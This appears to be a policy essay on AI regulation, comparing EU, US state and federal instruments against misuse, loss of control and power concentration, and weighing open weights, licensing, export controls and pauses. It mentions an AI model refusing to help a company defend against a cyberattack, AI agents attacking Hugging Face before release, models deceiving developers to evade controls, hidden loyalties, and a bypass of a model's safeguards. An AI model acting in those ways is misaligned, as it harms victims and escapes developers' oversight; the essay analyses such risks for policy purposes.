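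One objection to these political remedies is that they need the support of the people they would restrict. Presidents are unlikely to welcome a ban on tools they control. AI companies can spend heavily to oppose new taxes, and citizens may have less influence over the outcome each year.

Governments sometimes accept limits on their own power. The US Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. In 1978, Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which required the government to get warrants from a special court for much of its domestic intelligence surveillance. Politicians have a selfish reason to support such laws only if they expect to lose office oneday, because their opponents will then inherit any powers they leave behind.

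Presidents have also found ways around both laws. After 2001, for example, the National Security Agency monitored some Americans' international communications without the required warrants. The public found out partly because officials talked to journalists. An automated agency might have no officials who know enough to alert journalists, which is a strong reason to require automatic reports to the legislature and the courts.

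The objection is weaker for taxes and competition law, because these mainly restrict companies rather than the legislators who vote on them. It is strongest for limits on the military and the intelligence agencies, where the executive has the most to lose and can keep the most secret. The two rulings on Anthropic suggest that courts will sometimes resist the executive in this area, but not reliably.

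The best answer to the objection is to act early. Congress could ban the police from using fully autonomous weapons now, while few officers or officials have a stake in them. Once police forces have bought the weapons and dismissed the people the weapons replaced, a ban would be far more expensive, and a leader who wanted to ignore it would already have the weapons.

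## Which of the three risks do current laws and agreements cover?

So far, lawmakers have written AI rules mainly for misuse and loss of control. The newest rules for frontier models, in Europe and the United States, cover weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape their developers' control. Few of them limit what owners may do with a system that follows their instructions. Older laws on armies, privacy and monopolies also restrain powerful people, though they don't mention AI, so a fair assessment of this apparent gap has to include them.

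### The European Union

The EU's AI Act contains the most demanding binding duties for general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

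A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that they should do this for each major decision, including large training runs and releases. The Code therefore addresses loss of control earlier than a pre-release test would. As Stix and colleagues point out, the Code's definition of loss of control doesn't imply that it is irreversible, so developers also have to consider failures they could still correct.

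Concentration of power isn't one of the four risks. Developers must also look for other risks to safety, fundamental rights and society, and ALLAI gives harm to democratic processes as an example. This requirement could cover a model that helps someone seize power. But developers assess their own models, so the requirement is unlikely to expose a chief executive who plans to use one to take over a government.

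The Act does more to limit concentration of power through its list of banned practices, which took effect in February 2025. It bans scraping facial images to build recognition databases, using biometric data to infer people's political opinions, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. These bans apply to governments as well as companies and make it harder to track opponents. However, the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, which are the systems that would matter most in a coup.

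The Code is detailed but has limited legal force. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), following the Code helps a developer demonstrate compliance but doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Only official European technical standards create that presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models. A company can also decline to sign the Code, as Meta did in July 2025. It must still obey the Act, but it doesn't have to follow the Code's procedures.

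### California, New York and Illinois

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts only risks in which a model helps somebody make a CBRN weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

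SB 53 therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but its reporting rules are narrow. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the July attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries. Whether OpenAI had to report it probably depends on a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Schwab and colleagues cite an analysis by Gomez and colleagues, which found that the law doesn't require developers to report near misses and has no way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to count. Both gaps are important, because near misses are the least harmful way to learn about a system that might one day do irreversible harm.

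Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California's SB 53 does very little about concentration of power. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer needn't plan for a president who uses its model to dominate the country by legal means. The law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, but an engineer who discovered that a model had a hidden loyalty would have to connect it to such a danger or rely on other whistleblower laws. The provision most relevant to concentration of power is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

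New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows much the same model but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei, whose company supported all three state laws, describes them as transparency legislation. Such laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report critical safety incidents. This information helps outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but disclosure alone doesn't stop a dangerous release.

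### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied more on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works. Each also promised that an independent board committee would oversee the monitoring and the checks.

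The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that the monitoring should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and that companies should ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems "in unintended ways". The monitoring commitment mainly concerns misuse. The commitment on hacking and unintended access concerns loss of control, and would apply to what OpenAI's agents did in July. None of the commitments concerns who may give a model orders. A board committee might notice an executive abusing a model, but its assigned job is to oversee controls on the model's behaviour.

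No government body enforces the Accord. It doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, and leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Accord does acknowledge that turning its steps into law may make sense later.

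An executive order from June has a similar focus. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), it expands federal oversight of advanced models mainly for cybersecurity and asks for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

The Congress elected in November 2026 doesn't meet until January 2027, and any bill the outgoing Congress fails to pass will have to be reintroduced. One bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss of control is. Stix and colleagues quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which includes a system that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended, so the Amazon outage of December 2025 might count.

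| Instrument | Misuse and loss of control | Concentration of power | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control | Partly, through the wider list of risks and bans on some surveillance | European Commission for model duties, since August 2026; Code voluntary |
| California SB 53 | CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and crimes, evading control | Almost nothing beyond a plan for public compute | Attorney general, since January 2026 |
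| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | No specific duties | Attorney general, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety procedures, tests and critical incidents | None that Amodei describes | State law passed in early 2026 |
| White House Accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | None | None; signed in September 2026 |

### What the document counts show

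The table supports the common impression that lawmakers pay far more attention to misuse and loss of control than to concentration of power. But it covers only a few instruments, most of them written for frontier models. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It records which of 24 risks each document mentions and whether the document describes detailed measures against them.

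| Risk category | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112, or possibly 160 | 48, or possibly 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 21 | 1 |

The first row is uncertain because the study's appendix swaps the descriptions of this category and the one for fraud and scams. On either figure, misuse is covered much more often than power centralisation. Loss of control is not far ahead, as fewer than 6% of the documents mention AI pursuing its own goals, compared with about 3% for power centralisation. Including the category for dangerous capabilities raises the figure for loss of control somewhat, but that category also covers misuse. Loss of control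 and power centralisation differ more in how much detail they get, since only one document in the collection sets out thorough measures against power centralisation.

Even that may overstate the neglect of concentration of power. A government that uses AI to spy on its citizens is concentrating power, but the study counts surveillance as a separate category, which 130 documents mention. The study also leaves out most general law and gives a forgotten bill the same weight as a major executive order. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents, so small differences between categories are weak evidence. The collection ends before the incidents of 2026, which may have led lawmakers to pay more attention to loss of control.

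Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China that have no frontier developer of their own. Of these jurisdictions' provisions on assessing large-scale risks, 11 covered loss of control, 11 covered CBRN weapons and five covered concentration of power. Another 21 covered fundamental rights, and 15 covered democracy or the manipulation of society. So provisions that protect citizens from powerful institutions are common, but they rarely refer to concentration of power by name.

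The study treats loss of control and CBRN weapons differently from every other risk when deciding which documents are about general-purpose AI. Many documents never define the term, but they could still qualify if they responded to a risk specific to such models. Addressing loss of control, or AI that significantly helps people make CBRN weapons, was enough by itself. Schwab and colleagues reason that these two dangers come from advanced general abilities and don't arise with narrow systems.

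This test measures relevance, not how severe each risk is. Concentration of power would be a poor test because a police state can run on face-recognition cameras without general-purpose AI, and a company can dominate a market without any AI. The study therefore counts a market risk only if it could seriously damage a sector, it comes from general-purpose AI itself, and an identified body has to assess it. That rule is sensible, but it makes provisions on concentration harder to find than provisions on loss of control, so the method may explain some of the gap between 11 and five. The study also excludes defence and national-security law, where limits on automated armies would normally appear.

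Schwab and colleagues found 12 prohibitions on surveillance, including eight in the EU's AI Act, but only one on CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. Legislators seem to ban things more readily when they can build on established law, and privacy law is much older than concern about AI-designed pathogens.

A law may also mention a risk but do little to reduce it. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the study require anyone to share the results with a named authority, and more than half of the prohibitions don't mention any way to detect a breach.

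### Why Anthropic's proposal stops at four risks

Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 would go further than any of the American laws. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, which is included because it could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas. Amodei compares the scheme to how aviation regulators treat aircraft.

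He keeps the list short partly to stop governments from blocking models for political reasons, and he wants further safeguards against arbitrary decisions. If a model gave unflattering answers about a minister, the proposal would let the government block its release only with evidence that the model could, for example, help somebody make a pathogen. A government with a general power to protect "the balance of power in society" could call the model a threat to democracy and favour a friendlier company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, since the Department of Defense had declared it a supply chain risk three months earlier.

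Another reason to keep the list short is that regulators know too little. Amodei argues that rules written before a risk is clear tend to impose pointless work without addressing the real danger. He says this happened with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, where unimportant requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort. A laboratory can test whether a model finds software flaws, but not whether releasing the model will make one company too powerful, because that depends on competitors, customers and governments.

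Both reasons are good, but Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because the authority to block models over concentration of power could be used against Anthropic as it grows. The proposal shouldn't be the only law that applies to a company in that position.

Amodei looks to civil-liberties law to limit the power of the state. He cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the military to enforce domestic law. He considers such existing protections inadequate for powerful AI, so he proposes the separate limits on weapons and surveillance. His proposed right to AI advice could extend existing rights to due process or to a lawyer.

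To limit the power of companies, the essay relies on stronger internal governance and on the same tests, which don't measure an owner's influence. It doesn't propose any change to competition law. Its approach to company power is its weakest part, because it leaves companies largely responsible for designing the checks on themselves.

### Does older law already do the work?

The gap in AI law is arguably not a failure, because other laws already address some of the risk. Seizing power by force is a crime with or without AI, and antitrust law applies to AI companies as it does to other companies. Specialist authorities also have experience that a new AI regulator would lack. Britain's competition authority, for example, committed in 2024 to monitoring partnerships between companies that develop or supply the largest models. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act lets the Commission impose duties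 on the largest platforms without first proving that they abused their position, although it covers only certain kinds of service.

Loss of control is different because legislators had little law to build on. Criminal law punishes people, but when an AI system deceives its developer, there may be no person with criminal intent. It makes sense for legislators to write new rules only where existing ones don't apply. Repeating constitutional limits in an AI statute could do harm if the new wording were narrower.

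Coups are already illegal, but if that made new rules against them unnecessary, most AI laws on misuse would be unnecessary too, because making biological weapons and hacking into hospitals are also crimes. California and the EU added duties for developers because punishment comes too late after a mass killing, and some attackers don't fear it. Punishment is even less useful against a successful coup, since the people who should be prosecuted would control the prosecutors. The argument for preventive rules on pathogens therefore also applies to automated armies.

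Older laws also have gaps that AI widens. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company. Federal agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't apply to location data they buy on the open market. The Posse Comitatus Act restricts the armed forces but not police departments, so it wouldn't prevent a city from buying autonomous weapons.

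The gap is more serious for some kinds of power than for others. For market power, older law mostly provides the right tools, and competition authorities could use them faster with more funding. For surveillance, the EU has useful bans with a large exemption for national security, while the United States still has the data broker loophole. Congress could close that loophole without defining a frontier model or creating a new regulator.

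The failure is clearest for automated force, because none of the instruments in the table requires a military or police system to refuse an unlawful order, and older law assumes that the person who receives the order can refuse it. A duty to refuse belongs in the laws governing armies and police. Audits for hidden loyalties fit better in frontier-model laws, because only the developer has the training records that auditors would need.

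## When does a remedy for one risk make another worse?

A new law to fill these gaps will usually affect more than one risk. LawAI lists seven factors for lawmakers to weigh when designing an AI policy, including whether the policy concentrates power. Lawmakers can easily overlook this effect because a policy can make somebody more powerful without anyone intending it.

LawAI doesn't take a position on whether centralising or decentralising AI is safer. With many developers, one company may catch a fault that another missed, and a single failure does less damage. But competition can push companies to cut corners, and regulators have more companies to watch. The safer choice can also differ between chips, models and the applications built on them.

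### Closed models and open weights

A safeguard against attackers can also stop a victim from getting help. During the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face asked Claude to help analyse what was happening, but Claude refused, so the company turned to a Chinese model. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) blames the refusal on the kind of rules that Anthropic now wants Congress to pass. This is unfair to the proposed law, because Anthropic wrote Claude's safeguards itself.

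Closed models also give power to whoever can switch them off. In June, US officials learned of a way around some of the safeguards on Fable, a model Anthropic had released a few days earlier, according to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*. The Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government lifted the restriction within weeks. The episode helped prompt the British government to assess how much losing access to American models would harm the country, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. The US government could not have switched off an open-weight model running on a British company's own computers.

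The best argument for keeping weights closed is that nobody can undo their release. This matters for loss of control as well as misuse, because a developer can withdraw a closed model that behaves badly. Open weights let independent researchers examine a model without asking permission, but the researchers can't fix every copy if they find a problem.

Amodei also doubts that open weights do much to spread power. In an August post on X, he made an argument similar to Jones's, that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips, roughly the same companies as before. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he is right that a free model is of limited use to anyone who can't afford to run many copies of it. Open weights still give customers an alternative if a supplier cuts them off.

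Concentrated power can be hard to reverse too. If governments and businesses spend ten years building their systems around two closed models, publishing the weights then may change very little. A developer that withholds a model should therefore have to say which harm it is preventing and what would make release acceptable, and an outside body should review the decision every few months. Restrictions on most cyber capabilities would end soon, because open-weight models catch up within months, but restrictions on help with pandemic pathogens might never end.

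Companies also shouldn't be the only ones who decide which defenders get access. A public body could hear appeals from anyone a company has turned down, and could vet hospitals, newspapers and small software firms before an emergency. Hugging Face needed help immediately, so an appeal during the attack would have been too late.

### One project or many developers

Governments could go further and merge the leading developers into a single national or international project. This would end the commercial race between them, and one director could halt a dangerous training run without worrying that a competitor would carry on.

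A single project should also be easier to guard. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 23%. A single project would do worse only if it were more than four times as vulnerable as each company. That could happen, because it would hold everything a spy wanted in one place. The Manhattan Project had very tight security, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American bomb in 1949.

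The case against a single project is that its director would have exclusive access to the most capable AI, which is one of the ways a small group could carry out a coup. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, says that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks considers it "too powerful to centralize". Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, would like the leading companies to roughly tie for first place in a highly competitive market. A tie limits what any one company can do, but it is also when companies have the most to gain from cutting corners on safety.

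A national project would end the race between domestic AI developers but could intensify the race between countries, because other countries would have good reason to fear it. An international project would avoid this if the main rivals joined, but getting them to join would be hard. In 1946, the Soviet Union rejected a US proposal for an international authority to control nuclear materials. Even if everyone joined, the country that hosted the data centres could seize them.

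The project's rules could make it much easier to stop the AI than to use it. For example, any one of several member states could halt a training run, but starting a run or using the model for a new purpose would need most of them to agree. A member might block useful work for political reasons, but that would usually do less harm than letting one member use the model alone. Governments could also start with a joint centre that only tests models, which would provide some of the project's safety benefits without owning the most powerful system.

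### Licensing, testing and the charge of regulatory capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) defines regulatory capture as an industry co-opting regulation to put private interests ahead of public welfare. Sacks has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. The Washington Examiner quotes him as saying the company "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering".

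AI rules could plausibly favour large companies, because complying often costs large and small companies the same amount. If every frontier model needed a $10 million audit, one audit would take about 0.015% of a year's revenue from a company earning $65 billion, which was roughly Anthropic's annual pace in August. It would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that a company as large as Facebook could comply with new rules more easily than a small one could, according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026). Licensing can be worse than a fee, because the regulator can keep new companies out altogether. America's Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airlines in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

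The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that real capture is slow and happens mostly behind closed doors, whereas the debate over AI regulation is public and much of the public distrusts the industry. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) summarises his argument. Cowen agrees that the usual model of capture doesn't apply. He thinks the head of each leading AI company sincerely believes the world would be best off if that company won. If Anthropic is attempting capture, it isn't going especially well. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception for the company's latest proposals.

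Tabarrok's reply is more convincing about the current debate than about what would follow a new law. After a law passed, the public would lose interest, while the same few companies would keep meeting the same officials. Some of the current debate is also private. Anthropic shared a draft bill with a few congressional offices, and most people learned of it only when it leaked in October. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, says policymakers had wanted to see its ideas as a bill. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, Carney (2026) argues that big companies don't need to capture rules they created themselves.

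A chief executive who sincerely thinks his company is the safest will still like rules that keep it ahead, so the content of the rules is better evidence than his sincerity. Amodei points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic has asked for tougher tests for the most capable models than for less capable ones. Under such rules, the start-up with $20 million in revenue would pay nothing to comply.

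The exemption doesn't help every competitor. According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose because of its open models. Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could pay for any audit, but it couldn't obey a rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model after release. Lawmakers who worry about capture should therefore focus more on how a bill treats open weights than on what its audits cost.

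Townhall also prefers liability to audits, because the cost of liability grows with the harm a product does. Amodei said in November that complying with the rules shouldn't protect a company from liability, so rules and liability can work together. Liability alone isn't enough for the worst risks, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

Rejecting a licensing law wouldn't stop the government from restricting access to AI models. In June, it halted access to Anthropic's models without such a law and ended the restriction through informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. A president who can stop a release informally has more arbitrary power than an agency that has to apply published tests.

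Good design can reduce the remaining danger. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, with an independent evaluator's assessment to support its case. This would be slower than letting officials decide, but they would find it harder to punish a company they disliked. Sacks also warns of long queues for approval, which a legal deadline for each test would help prevent.

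Ramzanali and Lenhart want one new agency to handle both safety testing and market competition. Its staff might notice sooner when a safety rule protects the market leader. But companies would also have more to gain from capturing such an agency, so courts and the existing competition authorities should keep their powers.

### Agreements between companies to slow down

An AI company that slows down alone risks falling behind its competitors, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The companies could instead agree among themselves to slow down, but that might be illegal.

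The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models could easily count as an agreement to limit output.

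Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not accept safety as a benefit. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Judges might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought the product. But companies that lost might have to pay three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials approved of the agreement.

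Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the problem. Felstead shows that the legal risk of such a scheme depends on how firmly the developers commit to it.

| Arrangement | Risk under competition law | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
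| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Weak, because competitors may carry on |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one company's failed test still limits the others' output | Stronger, because the auditor can trigger a pause |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | High, and possibly illegal whatever its benefits | Stronger still, if they can verify compliance |
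| A law requires every developer to stop at a set threshold | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Strongest, because it also covers unwilling companies |

Unfortunately, the features that make a private agreement work, such as verification and penalties, also help to prove that it exists.

There are good reasons for competition law to be strict here. Companies that meet to discuss how fast to develop AI may also learn each other's plans and find it easier to keep prices high. Sacks told the AI companies in September to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". Amodei had written that it would help if the government mediated such discussions, or at least enabled them.

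Amodei would slow only the most capable models and would not restrict companies that are catching up. This would make the agreement a poor cartel, because customers could switch to those companies if the leaders raised prices. But once one of those companies reached the frontier, the limit would have to apply to it too, or the agreement would only change who was in the lead.

A law is the best solution, though Felstead sees no sign that one is coming soon. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, gives another reason to involve the government, which is that people would trust a slowdown more if the government called for it than if companies that might profit did. Until Congress acts, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain which safety agreements they would tolerate. They should accept only public,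 temporary agreements that never cover prices or customers and that require an official at every meeting.

### Chip export controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in late 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. The Trump administration has decided to let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. Chips are easier to control than software because nobody can copy them and each has limited computing power. Officials can also detect the largest data centres, some by satellite.

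Supporters of export controls argue that China's government already runs a high-tech surveillance state and would use powerful AI to strengthen it. According to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to coordinate export controls and access to chips. If the controls work, they prevent a powerful autocracy from gaining a capability that its citizens cannot check.

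Export controls also leave more of that capability in the countries that have the chips, above all the United States. They don't restrict what an American president does with AI at home or guarantee that allies will keep their access, as Britain discovered in June. The Washington Examiner treats Anthropic's support for chip restrictions as part of its attempt to hold back competitors. That interpretation has some logic, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight alternatives to Anthropic's models.

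Controls also tend to lose their effect. LawAI points out that they encourage target countries to invest in their own chips and train models more efficiently, and suggests that the Chinese company DeepSeek's efficiency may be an example. Other experts think people exaggerate this danger. The controls do little against small-scale misuse, since a criminal can rent a few chips or use someone else's model.

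American export controls could either raise or lower the risk of loss of control. If fewer countries could train frontier models, fewer would have to agree on safety limits. But a government that has fallen behind because of the controls has little reason to trust an American proposal to slow down.

Offering chips in return for verified limits could ease this conflict. Researchers have proposed chip components that would let inspectors detect large training runs without learning a company's secrets. The technology needs more work, and China would have no reason to accept it unless American data centres used it too. The United States could also promise its allies by treaty not to cut off their access to chips or models without notice and a hearing.

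### Instruments that help with all three risks

Some policies help with all three risks because they let outsiders see what is happening inside an AI company. LawAI notes that the chance of getting caught deters people far more than the size of the penalty, so a government may gain more from hiring good inspectors than from raising fines.

A company can use the same incident-reporting channel to report a user's attack, an agent's escape, or an attempt to give a model a secret loyalty. Current laws would have to define incidents more broadly to cover the last of these. As with loss of control, reports mainly help with small failures, and an executive planning to seize power won't report the plan.

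Whistleblower protection is especially valuable against concentration of power because an employee may hear what a model's owner plans to do with it, which no test of the model can reveal. Employees need a confidential way to send evidence to someone who can check it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", his post drew 165 million views, but Townhall devoted much of its response to who had funded his scholarship and his supporters. An inspector with documents could judge a complaint without relying on the complainant's reputation. The protection still only works if somebody sees the wrongdoing and is brave enough to report it.

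Independent audits can do the most of the three, because auditors don't have to wait for an accident or a complaint. They can check how well a company guards its weights, whether its monitoring works, and who can change a model's training. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan, who worked on AI in the Trump and Biden White Houses respectively, want Congress to require audits by independent experts under government oversight. Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat* criticizes the idea for favoring the largest companies, but exempting small developers would make that less of a problem.

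Doubts about the auditors' independence are harder to answer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets some funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. This doesn't show that METR's findings are wrong, but it is another reason for a public body to assign the auditors, and that body should publish any such ties. Like embedded evaluators, auditors need someone with the authority to act on what they find.

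The grid below compares these instruments with others. It assumes a basic version of each, without the improvements suggested above. The most debatable entry is the effect of chip controls on concentration of power, because the controls also weaken an autocratic rival.

| Instrument | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights and vetted access | Helps | Helps | Harms: a few companies decide who gets the strongest tools |
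| Open release of weights | Harms: attackers can remove the safeguards | Harms: nobody can recall a faulty model | Helps |
| Single national or international project | Helps | Helps | Harms: its director has exclusive access to the best AI |
| Licensing and testing | Helps | Helps | Harms: costs favour large companies, and officials can favour friends |
| Company agreement to slow down | Helps, by giving defenders time | Helps | Harms: competitors learn to limit output together |
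| Chip export controls | Neutral | Neutral | Harms: countries with chips gain power that others can't check |
| Research that makes models more obedient | Neutral | Helps | Harms: an obedient model also obeys a usurper |
| DNA screening and faster software repairs | Helps | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons | Neutral | Neutral | Helps |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the law covers tampering by insiders |
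| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Independent audit | Helps | Helps | Helps, if the company doesn't choose the auditor |

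## What would a pause on AI development stop?

Any law or agreement to slow AI down has to specify which work must stop. "Pause" can mean a halt to training, a halt to releases or several other things, and a developer can stop one of these activities while continuing the others. In the autumn of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their work and also released new frontier models.

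### Activities that a pause could stop

A pause could apply to any of five activities:

- Training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the developer rewards it for completing tasks. A halt to new training runs leaves existing models in use.
- Release. The developer stops offering new models to the public, but can keep training them and using them itself.
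- Internal use. The developer's own staff and agents can't use a new model until somebody has checked it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any release, so only a halt this early could have stopped them.
- AI-led AI research. The developer may use a new model for other work, but not to build its successor. The aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor".
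- Chip production and data-centre construction. The world's supply of computing power stops growing, but existing chips keep running.

The effect of a pause also depends on who stops. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A company that stopped alone for six months would probably lose its lead. If every American developer stopped, Chinese developers who kept up their pace would catch up within about a year.

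A pause with a fixed end date is easy to plan for, but the safety work may not be finished by then. A pause that lasts until a condition is met could go on for years, and somebody has to decide when the condition has been met.

Pacing lets development continue, but more slowly or only as fast as safety work allows. A policy can be both a pause and a form of pacing. For example, a three-month wait before each new model is allowed to do research pauses that model while slowing the industry as a whole.

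### Proposals for a halt

In March 2023, an open letter asked every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, more than 1,000 people from industry and science signed it, including Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The threshold was also vague, because OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so a competitor couldn't have known exactly when its own model exceeded it.

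An October 2025 statement signed by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked for much more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, a form of AI that doesn't exist yet and would far outperform people at nearly all mental work. A 2026 draft bill in the U.S. Senate quotes the statement's conditions for lifting the prohibition, which are "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce superintelligence, so a regulator would need something measurable to ban.

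The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, proposes limiting the compute used to train AI. Scher and colleagues published its draft treaty in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and further training of an existing model would be capped at 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 needed about twenty times the higher limit, so the treaty would stop the training of every new frontier model. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

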